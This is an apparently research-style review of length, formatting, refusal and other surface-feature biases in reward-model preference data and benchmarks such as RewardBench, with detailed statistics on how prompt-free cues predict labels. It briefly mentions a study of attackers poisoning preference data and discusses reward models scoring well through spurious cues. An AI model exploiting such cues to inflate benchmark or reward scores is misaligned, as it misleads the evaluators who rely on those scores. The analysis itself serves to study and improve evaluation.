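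A reward model can get the same pairs right for better reasons than length, so these results don't show that half of what the models learned was length. Singhal and colleagues therefore retrained the models on pairs balanced by length. Accuracy fell to 52.6% on WebGPT, 61.9% on Stack and 73.1% on RLCD. Some of that fall was to be expected, because the test pairs still favoured longer responses and balancing left fewer training pairs. Even so, 52.6% on the roughly 1,600 WebGPT test pairs is barely better than chance, which suggests that the original model had learned little there besides length and features that correlate with it. On RLCD the balanced model kept about three quarters of the original model's gain over chance.

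Balancing didn't always stop reward models from favoring longer responses either. Singhal and colleagues had each reward model score eight responses to the same prompt and correlated the scores with length. Before balancing, the correlations were 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. After balancing, the first two fell slightly below zero, but the third was still 0.62. Presumably the helpful and unhelpful replies in RLCD also differ in other ways that correlate with length, and the model learned those instead.

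An overall figure like 55.7% also doesn't show where length matters most. Singhal and colleagues tracked how strongly each model favoured the chosen response in every training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the preference stayed close to zero. When a model had a strong preference, it usually favoured the longer response, whether that was the chosen or the rejected one. So length can be a weak predictor across a dataset and still account for most of a model's confident judgments.

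All three datasets reward helpfulness. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data instead, it reached 68% accuracy and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. Short replies, such as refusals, are often the harmless ones. On labels like these, a rule that picks the longer response would probably score below chance unless it were reversed.

### Longer on average

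*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 widely used preference datasets. This suggests the tendency is common, but the datasets are not independent. Two are versions of UltraFeedback, and at least two others pool existing datasets. In one of the 14, the preferred responses are replacements written by GPT-4, so their length reflects GPT-4's habits as well as anyone's preferences.

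A difference in average length also does not show how often the length rule would be right. Suppose the chosen response is 10 words shorter in nine pairs out of ten and 200 words longer in the tenth. Chosen responses are then 11 words longer on average, but the length rule is right only 10% of the time. Real datasets are unlikely to be this lopsided, but the share of pairs in which the longer response is chosen still matters more than the average difference.

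The same problem affects the most detailed recent analysis of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations in which people picked the more helpful or the less harmful of two replies. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that chosen texts averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. Refusal phrases appeared in 72 to 73% of texts in both groups, and similarity to the prompt was almost the same. Being chosen had a correlation of 0.017 with positive wording and −0.007 with politeness. Rejected texts had somewhat more extreme toxicity scores, though most texts in both groups scored close to zero. Taken at face value, these results show little difference between chosen and rejected replies on any single feature. With a correlation of 0.017, guessing that the more positively worded of two unrelated texts was the chosen one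 would be right about 51% of the time.

This analysis may understate what a baseline could do, because Oprea and Bâra mostly compared all chosen texts with all rejected ones. Two groups can overlap and still differ consistently within pairs. If every chosen reply were one word longer than the rejected one, the two length distributions would look almost identical, but a rule that picks the longer reply would score 100%.

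The texts also seem to be whole conversations. Each HH-RLHF entry contains two versions of the full dialogue that differ only at the end. The average length of about 950 characters and the refusal rate above 70% fit whole conversations better than single replies. The shared text does not affect the 16-character difference, but it makes the two groups look more alike on every other feature.

HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. If people preferred longer replies when judging helpfulness and shorter ones when judging harmlessness, as the reward models of Singhal and colleagues suggest, the two tendencies would partly cancel in the combined data. Measuring the length preference separately for each type would show whether this happened.

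Oprea and Bâra also gave four features (length, toxicity, refusal phrases and similarity to the prompt) to a reward model that already read the conversation and the reply. Pair accuracy rose from 72% to 75% with length, to 78% with toxicity, and to 83% with all four. They attribute the gain to interactions between individually weak features. That is possible, but 11 points is a surprisingly large gain from features the model could mostly have worked out from the text, and the result needs replicating. It is also weak evidence about prompt-free baselines, since the model saw the prompt.

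*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is about attackers who slip bad examples into preference data, but its results on clean data are a useful reference point for the two datasets most often used in this research. A reward model built on FLAN-T5 XL, a mid-sized language model, picked the preferred response 71.8% of the time on a helpfulness subset of HH-RLHF and 72.6% of the time on SHP, the set of Reddit comments labelled by votes.

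In Zhang and colleagues' tests on SHP, T5-base got 0.066 bits from length alone, which gives a rough idea of how much of that accuracy length could supply. If the model's probabilities were well calibrated, its accuracy from length would be at most about 65%, which it would reach if it were equally confident on every pair. The accuracy would be lower if most of the information came from a few pairs with large length differences. Either way, length is probably at least as useful on SHP as on WebGPT.

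### Lists, jargon and flattery

Features other than length can also reveal which response was preferred. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, technical jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They first examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which pools several preference datasets and has been used to train many open reward models. When only one response had a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

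These percentages are not directly comparable with the length rule's scores because they leave out pairs in which both responses have the feature or neither does. A rule that picks the response with the list has to choose at random on those pairs. If exactly one response had a list in 30% of pairs, the rule would score 54.7% overall. Length differs in nearly every pair, so a length rule rarely has to choose at random.

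Bharadwaj and colleagues then measured whether models trained on this collection favored the five features more than people do. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore GPT-4o rewrites and differed mainly in the feature. Three people and three commercial language models judged each pair, and four reward models trained on the Skywork collection scored it.

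Averaged over all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The amount of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so people slightly preferred the versions without the features, while the reward model preferred the versions with them.

In the study, reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% in the training labels. This gap probably comes from the test pairs rather than from the models amplifying a preference in the labels, because the list was almost the only difference in the test pairs, while ordinary pairs differ in many other ways. People who judged the rewritten pairs liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs.

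Jargon and vagueness are better evidence of amplification. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, even though the training labels favoured jargon only slightly. That does not prove that the slight skew in the labels caused the larger one in the models, because jargon may have accompanied real expertise in the training data and the models may have learned to reward it for that reason. Training data can still shift this preference. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on new pairs in which the rejected response had extra jargon, the models' disagreement with people on jargon fell by 17.1 percentage points.

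With 100 pairs per feature, each of these rates has an uncertainty of several points, so small differences between features don't mean much.

### Two samples from the same model

In ordinary preference data, surface features are often correlated with which model wrote the response. If a better model also writes longer answers, a rule that picks the longer answer can succeed by picking the better model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, partly separated the two using PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with 21 language models. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four different models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. In later turns, participants rated two samples from the same model.

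Chen and colleagues computed twelve features of each response. Seven were meant to match qualities that a survey had asked participants about, such as being well written or relevant. The other five were length, lists and headings, positive wording, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers. They estimated how much each feature mattered to the ratings of 29,347 first-turn responses, allowing for the model that wrote each one and its position on the screen. Length had the largest weight. A response one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation got 5.56 more points.

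In later turns, the first-turn weights correctly predicted which of two samples from one model a participant would prefer for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54.0% to 55.6%. The features therefore carry a real but very small signal. If each prediction were equally confident, 54.8% accuracy would provide less than 0.007 bits of information per pair, compared with about 0.05 bits for the length rule's 63.1% accuracy on RLCD.

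One of the baseline's features measures how similar the response is to the prompt, so the baseline is not strictly prompt-free. That feature had the second-largest weight in the first turn, so a version without it would probably do slightly worse. But Chen and colleagues fitted the weights to first-turn responses from different models. Weights fitted to pairs from the same model might do better, and so might a classifier that reads the full text. A prompt-free baseline might therefore exceed 54.8% on these pairs.

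The weights also varied with the prompt. Length mattered more after longer prompts and in conversations about controversial topics, where its weight rose by 1.68 points. Participants penalised refusals less in those conversations. A baseline without access to the prompt has to use one average weight for all conversations or infer the topic from the responses.

### Does it matter who wrote the two responses?

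Judging by the accuracies, surface features seem to predict the preferred response better when the two responses come from different sources or when one comes from a deliberately bad prompt.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Source of the two responses | Baseline | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCD | The instructions used to generate the replies | Automatically generated, one with a prompt asking for bad replies | Length rule | 63.1 |
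| Stack | Upvotes | Answers from Stack Exchange users | Length rule | 59.6 |
| WebGPT | Human annotators | Model-written answers | Length rule | 55.7 |
| Skywork, pairs where only one response has a list | Several pooled datasets | Mixed | Pick the response with the list | 65.5 |
| Skywork, pairs where only one response has jargon | Several pooled datasets | Mixed | Pick the response with jargon | 54.4 |
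| PRISM, later turns | Participants' ratings | Two samples from one model | Weighted sum of twelve features | 54.8 |

One would expect this pattern because two samples from the same model under the same prompt tend to be similar, which leaves a baseline fewer differences to use. The logistic regression with a weight of 0.5 per 100 words predicts that a response wins 52.5% of the time when it is 20 words longer than its rival, and 68% of the time when it is 150 words longer. People's preference for length is the same in both cases, and only the length gap differs. An instruction to be unhelpful can widen that gap, and it also makes the label depend directly on whatever the instruction changed.

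But the table can't establish the pattern, because the rows differ in almost every other way too. RLCD's labels contain no human disagreement, which alone makes them easier to predict than WebGPT's. The subjects also differ, as do the baselines, which use a single rule in some rows and fitted weights in another. The WebGPT and PRISM results differ by less than a point, even though PRISM's baseline had twelve features and WebGPT's had one.

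The comparison within PRISM is more informative, because the same people rated both kinds of pair. The weight on length was 5.56 points when the responses came from different models and 1.84 when they were samples from one model. The weights on relevance, coherence and refusals also shrank by about half or more. This supports the idea that features matter less when one model wrote both responses. It is not a clean test, because the same-model pairs come from later turns, which differ from opening turns in other ways. The weight on length is also measured per standard deviation, which may be fewer words among samples from one model than among answers from several, so part of the drop may only be a change of units.

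However, a surface cue can be strong even when one model writes both responses. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, in its usual way, and again with a request to be concise or detailed. Their 25 human raters preferred the concise answer to the usual one 10.8% of the time, and the detailed answer to the usual one 61.6% of the time. If every concise answer was shorter than the usual one, always picking the longer answer would have scored about 89% on the concise pairs, even though nobody had asked GPT-4 for a bad answer.

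Hu and colleagues also tried to remove the difference in length by comparing each answer with a GPT-4 answer from the same 200-word band. The concise answers then won 29.6% of the time and the detailed ones 56.0%, so the difference in length accounted for part of the raters' preference. The rest may reflect content that the concise answers left out, or remaining length differences within a band, since answers of 40 and 190 words fall into the same band.

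## What do above-chance scores reveal about how benchmark pairs were built?

When a prompt-free baseline beats chance, the chosen and rejected responses differ in some regular way, and the method used to build the pairs usually suggests what the difference is. Benchmark makers want labels that nobody would dispute, so they need clearly worse responses, and good models do not produce enough of those on ordinary prompts. To get them, the makers generate the rejected response with a weaker model, change the prompt used to generate it, or ask for mistakes. Any of these can alter the text in ways that have little to do with why the response is worse.

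Two benchmarks from the Allen Institute for AI are documented in enough detail to trace how they were built. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled RewardBench mostly from existing test data, as described in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. It has 2,985 pairs in four sections, plus older sets of human preferences that count for half a section in the overall score. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions that people had typed to chatbots. In five of its six subsets, each prompt has one chosen and three rejected responses, so chance is 25%.

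| Recipe | In RewardBench | In RewardBench 2 | Trace it can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model against weak model | AlpacaEval, 290 pairs | Partly in Math | Habits of the two models |
| Human solution against a model's wrong one | PRM Math, 447 pairs | Not used | Layout and answer format |
| Refusal against compliance | Safety, 740 pairs | Safety, 450 prompts | Apologies, "cannot" |
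| Answer to a different prompt | Part of LLMBar, 226 pairs | Focus, 495 prompts | Length, polish, formatting |
| Correct text against text with a deliberate error | HumanEvalPack, 984 pairs | Partly in Factuality | Implausible details |

Nobody seems to have published the accuracy of a response-only classifier trained on either benchmark, or on the later RM-Bench or JudgeBench. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, includes a length-only baseline for RM-Bench, but that is a much weaker test. The evidence on what such a classifier would find is therefore indirect, and comes from a search for text patterns, edits to the responses, and the scores of ordinary reward models.

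### A search for patterns in RewardBench 2

Most surface-feature baselines need a person to think of the features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this step. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "the response has more than three bullet points". It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and the program discards near-duplicates.

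The program then runs every pattern on every response. If a pattern occurs in a chosen and b rejected responses, and is missing from c chosen and d rejected ones, its odds ratio is

(a × d) / (b × c),

which is 1 when the pattern and the label are unrelated. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of counts at least this lopsided arising by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is milder than Bonferroni's, limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted patterns to 5%. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass again on the 30% of the data set aside for this purpose.

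Ravuru and Srivastava built the method for natural language inference and ran its discovery stage on RewardBench 2 as a qualitative case study. They did not test whether any reward model uses the patterns.

| Subset | Significant patterns | Strongest pattern that does not use the prompt | Goes with | Odds ratio | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 0.82 |
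| Safety | 61 | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 0.89 |
| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 0.86 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| Ties | 195 | Bulleted list with under ten words | Chosen | 4.35 | 0.56 |
| Precise IF | 0 of 95 | None | | | |

A pattern's precision is the share of responses containing it that have the label it predicts. Outside Ties, three quarters of the responses are rejected, so a pattern unrelated to the label would have a precision of 0.75 for "rejected" and 0.25 for "chosen". The 0.82 precision of long responses for "rejected" in Focus is therefore only 7 points above chance, while the 0.47 precision of headers for "chosen" in Factuality is 22 points above chance.

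Setting aside 30% of the Safety responses gives about 135 chosen and 405 rejected ones. With those totals, an odds ratio of 25.5 and a precision of 0.89 are consistent with a pattern found in 8 chosen responses and 1 rejected one. The association is strong, but a baseline that used only this pattern would have to guess on almost every prompt.

The lists also leave out some cues. The program drops patterns whose precision is below 0.35, which is a low bar for "rejected" patterns but not for "chosen" ones. A pattern found in two thirds of the chosen responses and 44% of the rejected ones would have an odds ratio of 2.5, but the program would drop it because its precision would be 0.33. The filter can therefore remove common, moderate signs of a chosen response, which are the kind of cue a length rule relies on in other datasets.

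The second test is not fully independent of the first, because the split balances the labels but can put responses to the same prompt in both parts of the data. A quirk of one prompt can then look like a replicated finding. For example, one significant pattern in Ties, a subset of questions with several right answers (such as naming a colour of the rainbow), is the presence of Harry Potter house names, which probably comes from a single question.

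### A strong model against a weak one

In each of RewardBench's AlpacaEval subsets, one model wrote the chosen responses and another wrote the rejected ones. In the easy subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote all 100 chosen responses and Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot, wrote all 100 rejected ones. The other two subsets have 95 pairs each. One has chosen responses from Llama 2 Chat 70B and rejected ones from Guanaco 13B, and the other has chosen responses from Tulu 2 DPO 70B and rejected ones from OpenAI's older davinci-003.

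Within each subset, the model that wrote a response determines its label, so a cross-validated response-only classifier could approach 100% accuracy by learning to tell the two models apart. The name of the second subset, AlpacaEval Length, suggests that its makers considered length, but matching lengths would not hide the phrases a model tends to use.

Of the top 20 open reward models in the 2024 ranking, 18 scored above 90% on the Chat section, where these subsets make up most of the pairs. Models could score this high either by recognising good answers or by favouring the style of strong chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo's answers are presumably better than Alpaca's nearly every time, so the section's scores can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

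A complication is that reward models lean towards text from their own base model's family. RewardBench 2 measured this by collecting responses from eight models to 977 prompts and ranking them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen models. It compared average ranks because raw scores from different reward models are not comparable. Each group of reward models ranked text from its own family somewhat higher than the other groups did. The lean persisted when RewardBench 2 separated the reward models by training data, although training on Tulu's preference data also raised the rank of Tulu's text.

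If one model writes all the chosen responses in a subset, reward models from its family have a small advantage on that subset. In an extreme case in RewardBench, one of the ranked reward models, Tulu 2 DPO 70B, also wrote the chosen responses in 95 of the 358 Chat pairs. It scored 97.5% on the Chat section, but so did the 7-billion-parameter version, which wrote none of them, and both scores are too close to 100% to show any advantage.

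RewardBench 2 draws on many models, which weakens this cue without removing it. For Math, its makers sampled five answers from each of eight models, treated the majority answer as correct, and picked one correct and three incorrect responses per prompt. They checked every item by hand. A model that is better at mathematics will supply more of the chosen responses, so its habits will be more common among them.

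That is a likely source of the step-by-step phrase. The figures are consistent with the phrase appearing in 12 chosen and 2 rejected responses among the roughly 220 set aside for the second test. Someone who picked the response with the phrase, and guessed when there was none, would be right on about 40% of the prompts instead of 25%. The chosen answers are correct and happen to contain the phrase more often, so Ravuru and Srivastava go too far when they write that Math "rewards a didactic opener over correctness".

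Mixing generators does not always matter much. For Factuality, RewardBench 2 compared sets in which one model wrote all four responses with sets that mixed models freely. It found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. If recognising the generator had helped much, the single-model sets should have been harder.

### A human solution against a model's mistake

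For PRM Math, Lambert and colleagues paired reference solutions written by people with incorrect solutions generated by a model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper introducing a dataset of human preferences, reports that the chosen responses put the final answer in \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame around it, while the rejected responses put it after the heading "# Answer". If this holds for every pair, a rule that picks the response containing \boxed{} scores 100% without checking the math.

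Such a rule would noticeably affect the ranking. PRM Math makes up half of Reasoning, one of four full-weight sections, so it counts for 11% of the total score once the half-weighted older sets are included. Going from guessing to a perfect score on these 447 pairs adds 5.6 points overall, more than the 5.4 points that separated first place from third in the 2024 ranking. *HelpSteer3-Preference* cites artifacts like this one as the first reason for no longer using RewardBench to compare top reward models. The other reason is that the strongest models have little room left to improve.

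A baseline can show that the frame predicts the label, but testing whether a particular reward model relies on the frame requires changing the responses. *reWordBench* (2025) does this by rewriting RewardBench's inputs in ways that should preserve their meaning, or at least which response is better. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), some of the edits target the code, mathematics and safety pairs, where specific artifacts may bias reward models. The top reward models on the original benchmark were all brittle, and accuracy dropped sharply even after minor edits.

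Swapping the two answer formats gives an estimate of how often the format decides a model's choice. Suppose it does so on a share q of pairs, and on the rest the model is right a share k of the time whatever the format. Its accuracy is q + (1 − q)k on the original pairs and (1 − q)k after the swap, so the drop equals q. A 20-point drop would mean the format decided one pair in five. Giving both responses the same format would produce only half that drop, because the model would guess on those pairs and be right half the time.

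The estimate assumes that the edit changes nothing else. A reward model may also do worse on a format it has rarely seen, which is a different weakness. Language models wrote some of the *reWordBench* edits, such as paraphrases, and there is no strict guarantee that these edits kept the original meaning, although small manual checks looked reasonable.

### A refusal against compliance

Each of the 740 pairs in RewardBench's Safety section contains one response that refuses the request and one that complies. The refusal is the chosen response in 490 pairs, while in the other 250 the prompt only sounds dangerous and the compliant response is chosen. Always picking the refusal would therefore score 66% on the section and 100% on four of its five subsets.

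Each of the 450 prompts in RewardBench 2's Safety subset has one response that does not comply, which is always the chosen one, and three that do. A response-only classifier could therefore in principle solve the subset by recognising refusals. The strongest reward models score between 88% and 97% on it, but those scores cannot show whether a model can tell a request it should refuse from one it should answer.

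The patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava found are a crude version of this cue. Their main text gives apologetic refusals an odds ratio of 161, but in their full list that figure belongs to a pattern that requires both a prompt asking for personal information and a response containing a refusal phrase. A prompt-free baseline could not use this pattern. The figure is consistent with the pattern matching 22 chosen responses and no rejected ones. The zero count would make the formula divide by zero, and the usual correction of adding one half to each count gives 161.

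Apologetic language alone has an odds ratio of 25.5, and opening with an apology or refusal has an odds ratio of 15.6. The pattern for "cannot", "can't" and "unable" matches roughly 60 of the 135 chosen responses and 30 of the 405 rejected ones, so more than half of the chosen responses use other words to decline. Some may be partial refusals, which the makers' grading rules allow. A language model reading the whole text should recognise many more of these refusals than a word list can.

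This recipe also leaves traces in the rejected responses. Most recent models correctly refuse these requests, so to get compliant responses the makers included small and older models, plus one chosen for its weak safety behaviour, and used system prompts to keep other models from refusing. For requests such as a celebrity's home address, they told the models to make something up. An invented address usually contains numbers, which may be one reason responses with digits are more often rejected (precision 0.82, against 0.75 by chance).

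### A good answer to the wrong question

Pairs in which the rejected response answers a different prompt should be the hardest case for a prompt-free baseline, because both responses can be good answers to something and only the prompt shows which one is on topic. RewardBench has 226 such pairs from the LLMBar test set. Lambert and colleagues describe the rejected responses as ones that "superficially look high quality but answer the wrong prompt".

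Many reward models did worse than chance on the LLMBar pairs built with misleading prompts. Some of these prompts were existing ones similar to the original ("Neighbor", 134 pairs), and GPT-4 wrote the others ("GPTInst", 92 pairs). Starling-RM-34B, fifth in the 2024 ranking, scored 31.3% on Neighbor and 39.1% on GPTInst. One model built on Google's Gemma scored 17.4% on GPTInst, or 16 of 92 pairs. Random guessing would almost never score that low, so these models must have preferred something that the rejected responses had more of.

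The same cue may have the opposite effect in the Chat section. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on Chat but 31.3% on Neighbor, while Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 57.3% on Chat and 83.6% on Neighbor. A preference for polished, chatbot-like prose would help on pairs where a strong model wrote the chosen response and hurt on pairs where the polished text is off topic. This preference cannot fully explain the scores, because the top-ranked model, ArmoRM, beat chance on both sections (96.9% and 67.9%).

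The Focus subset of RewardBench 2 uses the same method to build new pairs. A language model slightly rewrote each human prompt three times, and the responses to the rewritten prompts became the rejected ones. In one example, a user asks about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The chosen response gives those reasons, while the rejected ones discuss the effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion. The makers checked the method by hand but did not check every item.

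Only the rejected side went through that rewriting step, and the search found 163 significant patterns. Rejected responses are longer, have more bullet points and bold text, and more often contain "In summary,". The odds ratio and precision for length imply that about 90% of the rejected responses exceed 300 words, compared with about 60% of the chosen ones. If the chosen and rejected lengths, on some suitable scale, follow bell curves of equal width, always picking the shorter response would be right on about 77% of pairs, and picking the shortest of four would be right on a little over 55% of prompts. No one has measured these accuracies directly, and the true figures could differ by several points.

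The prompts may be the cause, since people type short, untidy questions and a model asked to vary them may return fuller ones that call for fuller answers. The link between length and preference is the reverse of the usual one, so a length rule fixed on WebGPT or RLCD would score well below chance on Focus, though one trained by cross-validation on Focus itself would do well.

Some reward models score too high on Focus for length and formatting to explain it. RewardBench 2 reports Focus scores of 83% to 94% for its 8-billion-parameter-class models trained on the Skywork collection, and 71% to 76% for those trained on the Tulu preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models trained on the Skywork collection strongly favour lists, but in Focus lists are associated with the rejected responses. Following that preference would lower a model's score, so the high scores probably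 come from detecting that three of the responses are off topic.

### A mistake put in on purpose

Inserting an error into an otherwise identical text removes most surface differences. RewardBench's code pairs, taken from HumanEvalPack, each contain a correct program and a buggy one, which often differ by only one or two tokens. Length, formatting and style are nearly the same in both, so a surface-feature baseline has little information for telling them apart. Lambert and colleagues report scores from 35% to 97% on the Reasoning section, which is mostly code, so the pairs still separate reward models.

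A response-only classifier might still find some of the bugs. If a function called "is_even" returns true for odd numbers, a reader can see the mistake without the prompt. Cross-validation can also leak answers between folds, because the 984 pairs are the same 164 problems in six programming languages. Unless all six versions of a problem are in the same fold, the classifier can learn the right answer in Java and recognise it in JavaScript.

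A model leaves a larger trace when it writes a whole response with errors in it. For part of Factuality, RewardBench 2 added a system prompt telling the model to make subtle factual mistakes. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was then asked to pick the most accurate of the four. RewardBench 2 dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

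The benchmark's makers also compared items whose rejected responses contained errors that models made unprompted with items whose errors were requested. Reward models found the unprompted errors harder, and the makers concluded that reward models are good at noticing requested ones. They kept both kinds, with somewhat more requested errors, because unprompted errors alone would have left too few items.

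Induced errors may be easier to spot because they are cruder. One rejected response to a question about cricket formats claims that Test cricket has a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, which anyone who knows the game would reject without seeing the question. Another possible reason is that a model told to be wrong writes in a recognisable way, for example with more invented detail. Training a classifier to separate induced errors from unprompted ones, on responses matched for how serious the error is, would show how large this second effect is. RM-Bench uses a related method for its chat pairs, inserting factual errors into responses written by GPT-4o.

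The search found three weak patterns in Factuality. Rejected responses more often use adjectives such as "renowned" and "notable", with an odds ratio of 1.56. Headers are the strongest sign of a chosen response, but only about one response in twenty has them. Two language models decided the labels, so chosen responses may have more headers because those models favor them, or because stronger models use headers more often. Either way, a baseline could not gain much from patterns this rare or weak.

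### The subset where the search found nothing

Precise Instruction Following (Precise IF) tests whether a response obeys a constraint added to the prompt, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or avoiding the letter "u". All four responses to a prompt came from the same model, because with different models a good answer that broke the constraint might have been compared with a poor one that met it, and it would be unclear which was better. Code then checked which responses met the constraint.

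The choice also removes the generator as a cue. Because the constraints vary, a feature that marks the right response to one prompt doesn't help identify the right response to the next. None of 95 candidate patterns reached significance, which is consistent with the subset's labels depending on the prompt.

The subset is small, though, with 160 prompts. Setting aside 30% of the responses leaves about 112 chosen and 336 rejected for the search. A pattern that occurs in 30% of them would need an odds ratio of around 2.4 to pass the first test even half the time, and it would then have to pass the second. Weaker cues could easily be present but undetected. Ravuru and Srivastava also point out that their program would miss any cue it cannot write as a line of code, such as tone.

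Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring model in *RewardBench 2*, does best on the subsets with the most patterns, except for Ties. It scores 98.4% on Focus, where the search found 163 patterns, and 96.7% on Safety, where it found 61. It scores 84.6% on Factuality (three patterns), 77.6% on Math (four) and 66.3% on Precise IF (none). Ties has the most patterns, 195, but the model scores only 81.2% there, under a different scoring rule. The patterns may not be what produces the high scores on Focus and Safety, because any reader who has the prompt can also spot an off-topic answer more easily than a wrong step in a calculation.

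Ravuru and Srivastava found that, of ten patterns that predicted the labels in the natural language inference dataset MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, influenced neither model, although that test had only 27 usable examples. Two models trained on the same data can therefore rely on different cues, so a list of the cues in a benchmark does not show how a given reward model got its score.

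## When is it legitimate to prefer a response without seeing the prompt?

A prompt-free baseline can beat chance on a benchmark that has no artifacts. Some responses are visibly worse than others whatever the question was, and many responses contain enough information to infer the question. A score of 65% could therefore come from carelessly built pairs, from labels that reflect real differences in quality, or from both.

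### Flaws that show without the prompt

A reader can mark a response down without seeing the prompt if it says that 17 × 6 = 112, contradicts its own first paragraph, contains Python code that will not run, or puts Mount Everest in Peru. A few rare prompts would reverse that judgment, such as a request for broken code to use in a debugging exercise.

Some work on reward models would still count such flaws as artifacts. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides the causes of a preference into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and both responses, and context-free artifacts, which depend on the responses alone. Its examples of artifacts are length, bold type and stock openings, but the wrong product also depends on the response alone, so the definition would cover it too. To train artifacts out of a reward model, *RRM* adds pairs in which both responses answer some other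 prompt, and labels these pairs as ties. A correct and an incorrect solution to another problem would then tie, which is defensible because neither helps the user. With these pairs added, the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. But if everything that depends on the responses alone is an artifact, every prompt-free success is a flaw by definition. The narrower definition of an artifact, as a regularity left by the way the data were made, leaves open whether a given prompt-free success is a flaw.

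Liu and colleagues also prove that preference data cannot always separate the two causes. Suppose each unit of extra quality always comes with exactly 100 extra words. A model that gives quality a weight of 1 and ignores length then makes the same predictions as one that gives quality a weight of 0.4 and every 100 words a weight of 0.6. More pairs of the same kind will not help distinguish them. Real correlations are looser, so real data can usually distinguish the two models in principle, though it may take a great many pairs.

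### Guessing the question from the answers

The clearest evidence that models can infer a question from its answers comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open language models (Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) the answer options without the question. The tests were ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy was significantly higher than it would have been from always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 points, by Llama 2, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag.

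They then tested three explanations. To check for memorised answers, they showed the question with the right answer in all four slots, with blank options, or with no options, so that only a model that remembered the answer letter could succeed. The models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin.

Next, the models judged each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than showing all four options together, so part of the signal came from how the options compare. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time. A prompt-free baseline can likewise score each response alone or read both together.

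To test the third explanation, Balepur and colleagues had a model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. Its accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as when it saw only the options. Replacing the invented question with a random one from the test lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. They also read 50 of Llama 2's correct ARC answers and 50 incorrect ones. In 43 of the correct cases, one of the options answered the invented question, and in 18 of those the invented question meant the same as the original. In the incorrect cases, the invented question never meant the same as the original.

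Llama 2 recovered the original question 18 times in 50, which is impressive but leaves most of its correct answers without the question unexplained. When it invented a different, answerable question, a person who answered that question with the help of Google scored 0.293, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Artifacts may account for much of the rest. Of the three tests, accuracy without the question was highest on HellaSwag, the only one in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones.

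Newer models seem to be better at guessing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that 12 models all scored well above chance on ARC, MMLU and a set of graduate-level questions when given only the options, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. Balepur and colleagues also sorted 180 written reasoning traces by strategy. Some models used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the public questions in training, and a trace does not always reflect how a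 model chose its answer.

One of their examples shows how a shallow cue works. The question asks which item would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model picked the bottle.

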